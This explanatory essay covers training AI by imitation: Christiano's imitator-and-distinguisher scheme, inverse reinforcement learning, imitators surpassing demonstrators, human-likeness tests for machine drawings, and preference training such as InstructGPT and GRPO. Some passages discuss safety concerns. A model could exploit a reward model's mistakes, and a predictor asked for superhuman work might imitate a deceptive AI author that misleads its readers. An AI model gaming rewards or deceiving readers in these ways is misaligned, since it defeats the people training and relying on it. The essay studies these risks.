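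Only Hugh chooses actions for their effects on the world, and Christiano thought Eva's judgements added further protection against disasters. Hugh would hardly ever choose a catastrophic action, so if Eva could recognise such an action, Eva would treat it as evidence that the action came from Arthur. The developers could also reject any action that Eva thinks came from Arthur. This protection depends on how well Eva can recognise actions that lead to catastrophe, including those that do so much later.

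### Learning what the demonstrator is after

Another approach is to infer the human's goal and have the machine pursue it in its own way. If the robot inferred that the human wanted a standing pile, it could stack the blocks slowly and still meet that goal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* defines the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and learns behaviour from it.

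The method in Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turns out to be much closer to imitation than this suggests. One of their motivating examples is driving, where, as Abbeel and Ng point out, it is hard to write down exactly how a driver should trade one aim off against another. They assume that the demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from the next car, with unknown weights:

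R(s) = w₁ · φ₁(s) + w₂ · φ₂(s) + … + wₖ · φₖ(s)

The algorithm goes roughly as follows:

1. Measure the demonstrator's average for each feature.
2. Find the weights that give the demonstrator the largest possible lead over every policy trained so far.
3. Use reinforcement learning to train a new policy that does as well as possible under those weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no weights give the demonstrator more than a tiny lead.

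A policy that matches the demonstrator's average on every feature also matches the demonstrator's average reward under any weights, including the true ones. The algorithm therefore produces a policy that does about as well as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own standard, even though it may never identify that standard.

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* matches these steps to the three players. Hugh is the demonstrator, Eva chooses the weights in step 2, and Arthur learns the policy in step 3. Abbeel and Ng's "reward function" is a distinguisher, since its purpose is to separate the demonstrator from the imitator. Their method never does better than the demonstrator and reproduces every quirk the features can measure.

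It also relies on the learner being able to do as well as the human under any weights. To show what can go wrong otherwise, Christiano describes a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star but the AI can't learn to. Eva may learn the rule that whoever collects a star is human. An AI trained on that rule will spend the game chasing stars it never gets. It may finish with very few points, even if it could have scored as many as the human by playing differently.

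Under the halfway scheme, Hugh looks at Eva's rule and stops collecting stars. Eva has to find a different rule, and they repeat this until the AI can satisfy whatever rule is left.

Inferring the reward itself is harder than matching features. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) note in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that behaviour alone never determines the reward, because every behaviour is optimal for someone whose reward is always zero. A learner can identify the reward if the human is perfectly rational and the learner can set them a series of tasks, but the fully general problem has no solution. The robot could explain the collapsed piles as mistakes or as something the human wanted 5% of the time.

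Leike and colleagues also point out that acting on a preference can be a poor way to communicate it. Someone who wants coffee at eight every morning can more easily tell a robot so than make the coffee for several days while the robot watches. A variant called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning therefore treats the human as a teacher who acts partly to inform the machine, much as Hugh does. Developers must then specify in advance how likely each possible reward function is, which could be as hard as writing down the reward itself.

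### What the scheme asks of the human

If Eva uses a linear rule, Hugh may be able to read the weights and see that stars count for too much, but if Eva is a large neural network, he needs another way to find out what makes his work look human. Christiano suggested giving him detailed feedback so that he can learn by trial and error, or training Eva to be transparent or to explain its judgements.

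Hugh must then do the task in a way unnatural for him. A human player, for example, may find it very hard to move through a game the way an AI does. Christiano suggests giving the player an AI assistant that carries out instructions such as "move to point X", so that the player makes the decisions and the movements look like a machine's. An optimisation procedure could also search for a path close to the player's that Eva doesn't recognise as human.

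Christiano treats the scheme as a game between two teams, with Hugh and Arthur against Eva. The order of moves makes no essential difference in such a game, so Eva can go first. This makes Hugh's task easier, because he can study one particular rule and find a way around it instead of having to anticipate every rule that Eva might learn. But Eva has to train against all of Arthur's earlier strategies, or the two systems may keep cycling through the same strategies.

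Christiano suggested that researchers already do something like this informally, by choosing tasks that current systems can perform and demonstrating them in ways those systems can copy. He wanted to make the process explicit so that people could think about how it would scale.

Limiting the human to methods that the machine could also use could greatly reduce performance in a task such as engineering. A human who designs a jet engine this way may produce a worse engine than either the human or the machine would have produced alone. The demonstrations also show what the human is willing to do when the usual methods are off limits, rather than what the human would normally do, so the scheme is only as safe as the human's judgement about unfamiliar methods. Christiano proposed using later rounds of training to expand from the abilities they share to the machine's full range, but he was unsure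 how often that would work.

### The human ceiling

Imitation creates a different problem when the machine could do better than the human. A system that perfectly imitates a mediocre painter will paint mediocre pictures, even if it is capable of much better ones.

Leike and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind, agreed that a good enough imitator of a well-behaved human should be well behaved too, but they doubted that such an imitator could compete. They wanted machines to find creative solutions, such as move 37 in AlphaGo's match against a human champion. No human would have recommended that move, which turned the game in AlphaGo's favour, and a program trained only to imitate Go players would almost never have played it. They thought imitators could outperform people mainly by carrying out human sequences of actions faster and more reliably.

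They had other doubts. Only experts can demonstrate expert work, while non-experts can often judge the results. Like a recording of pen strokes, a recording of an expert's actions leaves out much of the thinking behind them, such as an analogy with a problem in a different field.

Leike and colleagues preferred to train a reward model on human judgements because they assumed that evaluating an outcome is usually easier than producing it. A machine trained with this reward model can find solutions that its users couldn't have found, but it can also exploit the model's mistakes. The researchers still saw imitation as a useful "stepping stone", because imitators could work as research assistants on other approaches to safety.

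Christiano replied on Arbital that a demonstrator with AI tools, like the user of the robot arm mentioned earlier, can do more than a person alone. If developers train a new AI to imitate the person together with the tools, the person can use that AI to produce better demonstrations, and so on. He suspected that this could make full use of the machines' abilities, though he called it a big open question. He thought the more serious problem was that imitating someone is often harder than achieving the same goal by other means.

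Leike and colleagues illustrate one way to build such a system, with the question of how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert could break this down into three easier questions:

- How many people live in Denmark?
- How many pineapples does each of them eat in a year?
- How long does a pineapple stay in storage?

With 6 million people, two pineapples per person per year and a week in storage for each pineapple, the answer is about 230,000. A model that had learned to break questions down as the expert does could do the same to each of the smaller questions, with thousands of copies working in parallel. Developers could then train another model to predict the final answers directly. No step would go beyond what the expert would do, but the whole process could answer questions that would take the expert a lifetime.

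This brings back the problem of the weaker machine. Each round makes the demonstrator more capable, because the demonstrator is a person with a better assistant. Eventually the next model will be unable to match the whole team exactly, like the robot that could do everything except stack the blocks in 3 seconds. Meeting halfway might help, but then the team has to limit itself to what the next model can copy.

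### Imitators that beat their demonstrators

Some evidence also suggests that imitators can beat their demonstrators without any help. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on records of human chess games from the website Lichess. The models learned to predict the next character in the list of moves, without access to the rules or a board. Each model's training data included only players rated up to a set limit, which was 1000, 1300 or 1500.

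The results depended on a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each move with the probability it has learned for that move. Lower temperatures favour the most probable moves, and near zero the model nearly always plays the most probable one. At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at a level of about 1500. The model limited to 1500 did not outperform its best demonstrators.

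Zhang and colleagues explain this with a theorem and a way around it. In their setting, k demonstrators are equally likely to supply the move y in any position x, so a perfect imitator learns the average of their policies:

f(y|x) = (1/k) · [ f₁(y|x) + f₂(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x) ]

In this setting, at a temperature of 1, the model's expected score is the average of the demonstrators' scores, so it can't exceed the best demonstrator's score.

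At a low temperature, an imitator can play better than the people it imitates, because picking the most probable move amounts to a majority vote. Suppose there are three players and five possible moves in every position, one of which is best. One player always finds the best move in openings, another in the middle of the game and another in endings, and each picks at random the rest of the time. Each player finds the best move in 47% of positions overall. A perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 does too, since it gives the best move a probability of (1 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3 in every position. But each of the other four moves has a probability of only 13%, so an imitator that always plays the most probable move is right every time.

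The vote works only if the players make different mistakes. If most of them make the same mistake, an imitator at low temperature will make it every time. Zhang and colleagues found that a lack of variety in the training games prevented their models from beating the demonstrators, and they link the 1500 model's failure to this. Most of the improvement came from a few positions, probably those where a weak player is likely to ruin a game with a single blunder.

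These results are compatible with Leike and colleagues' view that imitators can do better by smoothing out human inconsistencies. A rating of 1500 is also far below the level of play shown by move 37, since Zhang and colleagues rated the chess program Stockfish at 1552 on its lowest setting.

The improvement makes the imitation worse. If a perfect model of people's cat drawings always produced the most probable kind, it would draw only faces, like imitator A in the earlier table. When such a system plays a game, each move is still one that people make. But no person plays hundreds of moves in a row without an individual lapse, so a distinguisher that saw enough of the system's games could probably tell it from a person.

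Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this effect "skill denoising" in a follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, and list two others, "skill selection" and "skill generalization". They study these with simulated experts who each know part of a network of facts, and again find that variety in the data helps. Zhang and colleagues' theorem does not rule out something like skill selection, because it assumes that every demonstrator is equally likely to supply any example. In real data, people who know about chess endings write more about them than people who don't, so a model that imitates whoever usually writes on a subject may outperform each of the writers overall.

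### Predicting a person and predicting the world

The models in these arguments imitate a particular person or group. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues that a powerful language model is better understood as a predictor of the world. It is trained on text from the internet, and what people write depends on what is happening around them. To predict that text well, the model needs to represent those surroundings as well as the writer.

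Such a predictor can produce better work than the average person if its users describe circumstances in which better work would appear. But a very good result is also evidence about who produced it. An exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from exceptional human players in 1990, but almost certainly came from a computer by 2022.

Suppose AI programs play 1% of the games in a collection, and half of their games reach a standard that only one in 10,000 human games reaches. A model asked to predict a game of that standard should then assign a 98% chance that the player is an AI. Asking for a high-quality game therefore makes the model stop imitating humans, even if nobody intended that.

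This is harmless in chess. Hubinger and colleagues worry about harder requests, such as a request for a full solution to AI safety. If no human seems likely to write one, a good predictor may conclude that the most likely author is a powerful AI, possibly one that wants to mislead its readers. The model's guess at what such an AI would write could be dangerous even if the model were no more capable than a person. Developers could try to remove AI-written text from the training data or use only older data, but they would lose useful material, and the model might still infer that AI systems exist.

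Hubinger and colleagues therefore accept a limit, but set it much higher than one demonstrator's ability. They would restrict the model to what some conceivable group of highly capable people could do, for example in five years of work under perfect conditions. They also advise against asking for more than the model can deliver, since a more ambitious request makes an AI author more likely without improving the answer. Developers could try increasingly demanding requests and stop when the results no longer improve.

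Even below that ceiling, imitating people may waste some of the machine's abilities. Language models solve hard problems better when they write out intermediate steps, and a model that imitates a human will divide the problem as a human would. Those steps suit human strengths, so they may make little use of what the model does best and rely on what it does worst.

One remedy is to have the model predict people whose strengths resemble its own, but the closer the resemblance, the more likely it is that the supposed person is an AI. Another is to have it predict a human whose explicit task is to divide up the problem for a machine, much as Hugh would have to. Hubinger and colleagues think this may be somewhat safer, although it still indicates to the model that there are AI systems in the world it is predicting.

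## How close machine drawings come to human ones

Researchers have compared machine drawings with human ones in four main ways. They ask judges who made a drawing, check whether anyone can recognise what it shows, measure how varied a set of drawings is, and look at whether the variation follows the same pattern as people's. A machine can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. Four imaginary machines that draw cats show how:

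| Machine | Each drawing passes for human | Recognisable | Varied | Varies as people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands in the same human drawing every time | yes | yes | no | no |
| Prints a different clip-art cat each time | no | yes | yes | no |
| Makes a different hasty scribble each time | yes | no | yes | no |
| Draws faces, bodies and scribbles in human proportions, but with a ruler | no | mostly | yes | in subject, not in line |

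### Judges who compare people with a machine

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) ran several "visual Turing tests" on their model, which represents handwritten characters as programs. In the basic test, a judge saw an unfamiliar character and two grids of nine new versions of it, one drawn by nine people and the other by the model. The judge had to pick out the model's grid. Judges were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and only 3 of 48 did reliably better than chance.

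Judges caught weaker versions of the model, so the test was not trivial to pass. They were right 80% of the time when the researchers removed part of what the model had learned from other alphabets, and 65% of the time when it could no longer build characters out of parts.

Another group of judges watched videos of a person and the model drawing the same character. They correctly identified the model 59% of the time, or 71% when its stroke order and direction were randomised. The model therefore imitated finished characters somewhat better than the process of drawing them.

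Judges can average near 50% even when some of them can tell human and machine drawings apart. In one task, people and the model invented new characters to fit a foreign alphabet, and judges were right 49% of the time. But 8 of the 35 judges did reliably better than chance and 10 did reliably worse. A judge who is reliably wrong can tell the two apart but has the labels reversed. A distinguisher that gets feedback during training would learn to swap the labels.

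Lake and colleagues point out that the model also did not explicitly represent some things people know about characters, such as symmetry, parallel lines, and the fact that the bar across a 7 is optional. Most judges couldn't use these gaps to identify the model's drawings from nine examples.

Papers on newer sketch generators often report a "human-likeness" score that involves no human drawings. For *StableSketcher* (2025), participants ranked the outputs of five models by how much they looked like a person's sketch. The new model's average rank was 1.7, and the next best model's was 2.2. Raters for *SketchFlow* (2026) similarly judged which generated sketch looked more naturally hand-drawn. These comparisons show which model's sketches look most human, but those sketches might still be easy to tell from a person's.

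### Telling AI pictures from human art

The largest such test on art is the AI Art Turing Test, which the blog Astral Codex Ten ran in late 2024. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed the answers of the 11,123 people who took it. Each respondent saw 50 pictures, 24 by people and 26 by AI, and said which ones people had made. The human works were well regarded and ranged from fifteenth-century panel paintings to recent digital illustrations. The median respondent got 60% right.

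This figure depends heavily on how the pictures were chosen. People who make AI art submitted the AI pictures, and they presumably sent in good ones. The test therefore shows that AI users can produce and select pictures that pass for human art, but it doesn't measure how often a generator's ordinary output would pass.

People do about as badly with photographs. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, had 165 users sort real photographs from images made with Midjourney, 20 at a time. They were right 54% of the time, but Pavão had deliberately chosen difficult cases. Accuracy also changes over time, according to *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), because viewers learn new cues while generators improve.

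Judges use some cues that have little to do with what a picture shows. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) reports an experiment in which 153 people looked at real photographs and ones that an AI had partly edited. They correctly identified 71.6% of the real photographs and 63.8% of the edited ones. When the edited pictures lacked a faint trace that editing normally leaves across the whole image, people correctly identified 56.2% of them. Automatic detectors also rely on such traces. Such a detector could do very well without any information about how people draw, and then fail when a generator stops leaving the trace.

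Judges are also more likely to think a person made a picture if they like it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that respondents called their favourite picture human 76.6% of the time, while everyone else called the same pictures human 54.6% of the time. After adjusting for differences between people and pictures, the gap was 22.1 percentage points. It was about the same whether AI or a person had made the favourite, and it appeared for all 50 pictures.

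There are at least two explanations. People may take their enjoyment of a picture as evidence that a person made it, or they may enjoy it more if they already think a person made it. This test can't separate the two, because respondents named their favourite after judging all the pictures. Chen and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people rated each poem before guessing its author, and found the same link. If the first explanation is even partly right, training an imitator to fool human judges would also train it to please them, and it might learn to draw more attractive cats than people do.

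### What a judge's accuracy can establish

Total variation, the measure used earlier for the block-stacking robot, sets a limit on any judge's accuracy. If half the pictures are human and the judge sees one at a time, then

accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ · (total variation)

If a judge correctly identifies whether a machine or a human drew a picture 60% of the time, over many random pictures, then the total variation distance between the machine's distribution and the human one is at least 0.2. The true distance could be far higher, because a human judge may miss differences.

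The judge's accuracy also depends on how many drawings the judge sees. Imitator A from the earlier example draws only cats' faces, while people draw faces 70% of the time. Even an ideal judge who knows the human proportions will be right only 65% of the time from a single drawing. But people draw nine faces in a row only about 4% of the time, so a judge who sees nine drawings from the same source and answers "machine" whenever all nine are faces will be right 98% of the time.

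Lake and colleagues' grids of nine gave judges some chance to notice such a lack of variety. The art test didn't, because it mixed pictures from many artists and many AI users, and participants judged each picture separately.

### Variety and recognisability

Boutin, Singhal and colleagues (2022), in *Diversity vs. Recognizability*, measured variety directly. They gave models one example of an unfamiliar handwritten character and had them generate new versions. A separate network f turned each version vᵢ into a list of numbers that describe its shape. The diversity of N versions is the standard deviation of these descriptions around their average f̄:

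diversity = √( Σ ( f(vᵢ) − f̄ )² / (N − 1) )

To measure recognisability, the researchers gave a second network one example of each of 20 characters and tested whether it matched each generated version to the right one. A model could make perfectly recognisable characters with no diversity by copying its example exactly, or very diverse ones that nobody can recognise by making random marks. The researchers therefore also scored characters drawn by people and measured how far each model's scores were from the human ones.

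Models trained against a distinguisher produced recognisable characters that were too similar to one another, while variational autoencoders produced more varied characters that were harder to recognise. Boutin and colleagues attribute this to a difference in training objectives, the same one that separated imitators A and B.

One type of autoencoder showed a similar trade-off. Increasing the number of examples per character that it was shown together in training from 2 to 20 raised recognisability from 53% to 96% but lowered diversity from 2.4 to 1.2. One version came almost as close to the human point as possible, but only on average. It matched people well on some characters and poorly on others.

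These characters were an easy test of variety, because the people who drew them were copying an example as accurately as they could. *Diffusion Models as Artists* (Boutin, Fel and colleagues, 2023) therefore used sketches from *Quick, Draw!*. Diffusion models came closest to people, but a gap remained. The researchers also asked participants to mark the parts of a drawing that matter most for recognising it, and compared these with the parts that mattered most for the models. People relied on fewer and more localised features than the models did.

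A year later, Boutin, Mukherji and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Representation Matters*, concluded that the gap was "almost closed". Instead of diversity, they measured originality, the average distance between a drawing and the example, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their diffusion models worked on compressed codes, and the best version trained the compression to give drawings of the same thing codes close to that of a typical example. That version came within 0.04 of the human point, compared with 0.15 for one that learned to sort drawings into categories. The parts of a drawing that mattered to the model also matched people's choices better.

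I would read "almost closed" narrowly.

The human point is an average over many drawings, so two quite different sets of drawings can share it. If people vary their cats by changing the pose and a machine varies them by changing the ears, the two sets could get the same originality score. The researchers had also split the *Quick, Draw!* categories into visual concepts, so that digital and analogue clocks, for example, counted as different things. This makes sense for a test that starts from one example, but it means the test doesn't check whether a model draws each kind as often as people do, which is where imitator A fails.

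### Sketches with very little detail

Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues (2023) tested in *SEVA* whether machine sketches mean the same things to viewers as human ones. They collected about 90,000 sketches of 128 kinds of object from people who had 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds to draw each one. The machine sketches came from CLIPasso, a program that adjusts a fixed number of curves, in this case 4, 8, 16 or 32, until a vision model represents the sketch and a photograph in similar ways. Other participants then said what each sketch showed, choosing from 1,854 labels.

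The task was hard even with human sketches. The intended label made up 3% of answers for the 4-second sketches and 20% for the 32-second ones. CLIPasso's sketches were about as recognisable as people's at each level of detail.

Comparing all the labels viewers gave, including the wrong ones, was more revealing. Mukherjee and colleagues did this using a distance based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They found that the labels for human and machine sketches of the same object were most alike when the sketches were detailed, and grew further apart as the sketches got sparser. When limited to a few strokes, people and the program seem to keep different features of the object. For instance, a person's sparse sketch of a lion might look like a cat, while the program's might look like a flower, even if viewers recognise both as lions equally often.

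A limit of four strokes isn't equivalent to a limit of four seconds, so some of the difference may come from the limits. CLIPasso was also the only generator tested, and it optimises each drawing to resemble a photograph instead of learning from people's sketches. The result shows that drawings can be equally recognisable without conveying the same meaning, but it provides little evidence about how well a generator trained on human sketches would do.

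### Which people, and drawing for whom?

These comparisons all depend on which people made the human drawings. Mukherjee and colleagues' participants were English speakers in the United States, and about 90% drew with a mouse or trackpad. *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (2026) found considerable variation in how people draw the same concept, both within and between cultures. An AI could match the worldwide average and still draw differently from people in any particular country.

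How people draw also depends on why they are drawing. *SEA* (2026), which introduces a measure of how efficiently a sketch conveys its subject, notes that *Quick, Draw!* ends a drawing as soon as the game's model guesses the word or time runs out. Many of the sketches are therefore incomplete. A model that matches them perfectly has learned to draw as people do in that game, but someone who asks it for a cat may want a finished drawing.

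### Creativity in current models

*PainterBench* (Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, 2026) tested 14 language models that can process images, including GPT-6 Astra, on a drawing task from creativity research. The model starts with a shape it can't erase, such as a curved line or the outline of a pair of scissors, and has to turn it into the most original drawing it can. It draws by calling tools for elements such as lines and circles, sees the canvas after every turn, and decides when to stop. Each model worked on 30 shapes, five times each, for a total of 2,100 drawings.

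Twelve raters judged each of these drawings, and 300 human ones, without being told which were which. The averages, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Recognisability | 0.53 | 0.45 |

Eleven of the 14 models beat the human average for creativity, and GPT-6 Astra scored highest. Only four beat the human average for recognisability. The human drawings came from an existing collection with similar but not identical starting shapes, so the comparison isn't exact. Individual raters agreed only weakly about creativity, although averages over twelve raters were fairly reliable.

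Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender found that the models' drawings were far from the distribution of human drawings. The task asked for originality, so a higher creativity score doesn't make the models better imitators. A model trying to draw as people do should have scored about 0.41.

They also found that automatic scoring can work well on human drawings but poorly on machine ones. An existing program called AuDrA predicts people's creativity ratings of human drawings well, with a correlation of 0.80. On the models' drawings, its scores mostly followed the amount of ink on the canvas, with a correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.69 on human drawings. This weakens Boutin and colleagues' argument that their comparison is fair because the same networks score both people and machines.

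Language models have a similar weakness when they judge drawings. *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026) compared their ratings of human sketches with people's ratings and found that part of the agreement came from how densely the lines filled the picture. After the researchers adjusted for this, the correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.17 to 0.56, depending on the model.

### Sameness across outputs

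Each model in *PainterBench* returned to a small set of ideas when it repeated the task. A rater who sees only one drawing may find it very original, because the repetition shows only across many drawings by the same model. The image generators that kept setting clocks to ten past ten had the same problem.

The best-known claim about sameness in AI output concerns text, not drawings. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a language model's answers to an open-ended request are strikingly similar to each other and to other models' answers. In its main example, the answers to a request for a metaphor about time form just two clusters.

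Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute this. When they analyzed what each metaphor compared time to, several methods contradicted the two-cluster description. They also object that the original work compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests. Any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe, which accounts for much, but not all, of the measured similarity. They found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, and they leave open whether the hivemind effect is real.

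The same objection would apply to a study that found that a generator's drawings of cats resemble each other more than they resemble its drawings of bridges. To show that the generator lacks variety, researchers would have to compare its cat drawings with the same number by different people who were given the same request.

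## What people do and what they want

A generator that matched people on all of these measures could still disappoint its user, because what people draw may not be what she wants. If one in ten human drawings of a bicycle shows a frame that nobody could ride, one in ten of the generator's will too. If people who are asked to draw a nurse nearly always draw a woman, the generator will too. It will also reproduce work that people made for other purposes, such as hurried sketches for a guessing game or watches set to ten past ten for an advertisement.

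Suppose a user asks for "six cats in a row". A typical human picture with that caption might show five cats or seven, because some people lose count. If this user drew it herself, she would draw six circles with ears and whiskers, the last two squeezed against the edge of the paper. But she is making a counting book for her daughter, so she wants exactly six cats, well spaced and better drawn than she could manage.

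A model trained for likelihood on a collection of pictures is trained to produce typical ones, and Christiano's copycat is trained to produce what the person it imitates would draw. Neither is trained to produce the picture she wants. She can narrow the gap by describing the picture in more detail, but only if captions in the training data mention such details. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of file size. People rarely mention it in captions, so asking an image generator for a smaller file doesn't work.

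Language models have the same problem. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next word of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

### From demonstrations to a score

Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, hired 40 contractors and used their work to turn GPT-3, a model that predicted web text, into InstructGPT. Their method became the usual remedy:

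1. The contractors write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developers train the model to imitate these. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model produces several answers to each of a larger set of prompts (33,000 for InstructGPT), and the contractors rank them.
3. The developers train a reward model to predict which answer the contractors would prefer.
4. They use reinforcement learning to train the model from step 1 further, so that it produces answers that the reward model scores highly. This took 31,000 prompts and no further human answers.

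In the first step, the model still imitates people, but the developers choose people who are trying to give users what they want. For the request for six cats, they would pay illustrators to draw exactly six. The model is then trained to draw what a competent illustrator would draw, which is closer to what the user wants but limited by the illustrators' skill and their guesses about what she has in mind.

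The reward model gives each output a score r. In the standard formula, the probability that a person prefers picture A to picture B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If a picture of six cats scores 3 and a picture of five scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the six cats 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to give high probability to the choices people made. This is likelihood training again, so the reward model imitates people's judgements, including their mistakes, just as a generator imitates people's drawings and the mistakes in them.

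People need to know less to compare results than to demonstrate a task. As Leike and colleagues explain, a demonstrator has to know which actions lead to a good result, while someone judging the result can leave the learner to work that out. The user can tell that there are six cats without knowing where to put the first one to leave room for the rest. But Leike and colleagues note that checking a bare "yes" or "no" can take as much work as answering the question, although an explanation of the answer may be easier to check.

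Each stage of training improved InstructGPT. Contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and to those of a model trained only on demonstrations about 73% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

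When prompted to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but it was not significantly better on two tests of bias. It also did worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests until the developers mixed in more training to imitate the original web text. Training on the contractors' preferences alone had not preserved those abilities.

Ouyang and colleagues claimed only that InstructGPT fits the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers. Contractors who had supplied no training data liked its answers about as much as those who had, which suggests that the model hadn't just learned the tastes of a few individuals, but doesn't show that people from very different backgrounds would agree.

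### Current practice

Developers have since simplified some steps and replaced others. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the generator directly to raise the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can use the result as the reward. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) cites DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason from such rewards with relatively few demonstrations.

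Training for image generators changed in the same way. Developers at first mostly used chosen examples and have more recently turned to preferences and reinforcement learning, according to *Lens* (2026), a report on training an image generator efficiently. Preferences suit images well because, as the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) notes, people can often compare two images more reliably than they can rate one.

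A common method for images is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *Flow-GRPO* (2025) applied to flow-matching generators. The model draws a group of pictures for one request, perhaps 24, and a scorer rates each one. The training then makes pictures like those above the group's average more likely and pictures like those below it less likely. Each picture's weight is

(its score − the group's average) / (the group's standard deviation)

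Suppose 6 of the 24 pictures have exactly six cats and score 1, and the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has a weight of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If every picture scores 0, the model learns nothing from the group. With a 1% chance of success per picture, this happens in 79% of groups.

### How much the fit to the request improves

The gains can be large. GenEval, a common test of whether images match their captions, uses an object detector to check details such as the number of objects in a picture. Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score on this test from 0.63 to 0.95. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, examined where this gain came from. They generated 32 pictures for each of 553 requests not used in training, and required each picture to contain the exact number of objects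 requested. The official rule is looser and accepts extra objects, so a picture of eight cats passes when the request was for six.

The last column of the table shows how many attempts the original model needs, with a judge picking the best one, to match the trained model's success rate on a single attempt.

| Request | Before | After | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 84% | 98% | 4 |
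| Two objects | 50% | 95% | 10 |
| A given number of objects | 55% | 94% | 8 |
| An object of a given colour | 71% | 89% | 5 |
| Two objects, each of a given colour | 37% | 79% | 8 |
| One object in a given position relative to another | 16% | 94% | more than 128 |

For every kind of request except the last, the training mostly made the model do reliably what it already did some of the time. Zhang and Liu call this "sharpening". A developer could get about nine tenths of the gain on these requests by generating eight pictures with the original model and keeping the one the judge scores highest.

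With position, by contrast, the original model never succeeded in 32 attempts at 31 of the requests, such as "a cup left of an umbrella", while the trained model succeeded at these 93% of the time. When the original model drew both objects for these requests, it arranged them correctly only 5% of the time, compared with 98% after training. Zhang and Liu think the failures had a common cause, that words for position had little effect on what the original model drew, so successes on some requests could correct the fault on others. Black and colleagues had earlier seen something similar with a model that could not draw "a dolphin riding a bike" at all until it was trained on many requests of that kind.

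It is unclear how much of the original fault came from faithful imitation. People may write "a cup and an umbrella" without caring much which is on the left, or the model may have failed to learn a pattern that was in the captions. In either case, the training did much more than teach the model to choose among the pictures it would otherwise have drawn.

In a few failures, the image fit one meaning of the request but the detector checked for another. Asked for "a purple bear", the original model drew a purple toy. The detector classed it as a teddy bear and marked it wrong, though many users would have been happy with it. The trained model still drew toys because its training penalized moving away from the original model. A version trained without the penalty drew bears the detector accepted, but always in the same pale style.

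### What happens to variety

Zhang and Liu predict that this kind of training will reduce variety wherever it raises the success rate. GRPO trains a generator to turn more of its starting noise into pictures like the successful ones, so it no longer draws the other pictures it would have made from that noise.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured a severe case in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the generator FLUX.1-dev to score highly on HPS-v2.1, a scorer that other researchers had trained on human preferences between images. They then gave the generator 3,200 requests for particular kinds of face, artistic style, layout and lighting. The last column shows the results of their own method, which corrects the scorer.

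| | Before training | Flow-GRPO | Corrected scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS-v2.1 score | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Fit to the request (GenEval) | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Range of artistic styles | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Range of lighting and tone | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Sameness of faces (lower is better) | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

As the model's preference score rose, its pictures matched the requests less closely, and it drew nearly identical faces when the requests called for different ones. Flow-GRPO also produced the large GenEval gains in Zhang and Liu's study, though with a different generator. The main difference is probably the scorer, since GenEval rewarded the right objects in the right places and the preference score rewarded a general look.

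Chen and colleagues trace the problem to the scorer's bias toward smooth, glossy pictures. In one example, a request for a minimalist image produced an oily, over-rendered one, which the scorer rated highly but a person did not. They found that adding the word "realistic" to the request lowered the scorer's rating of such pictures, so they learned a similar adjustment to the scorer's internal representation of requests and trained the generator on the corrected scores. Their results suggest that preference training need not destroy variety, but they ran the competing methods themselves, so independent tests would be useful.

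A user who wants one picture for a counting book may not mind the loss of variety. The loss matters more across many users, who want different things but all get the look that the scorer rates highest.

### Writing the number instead of drawing it

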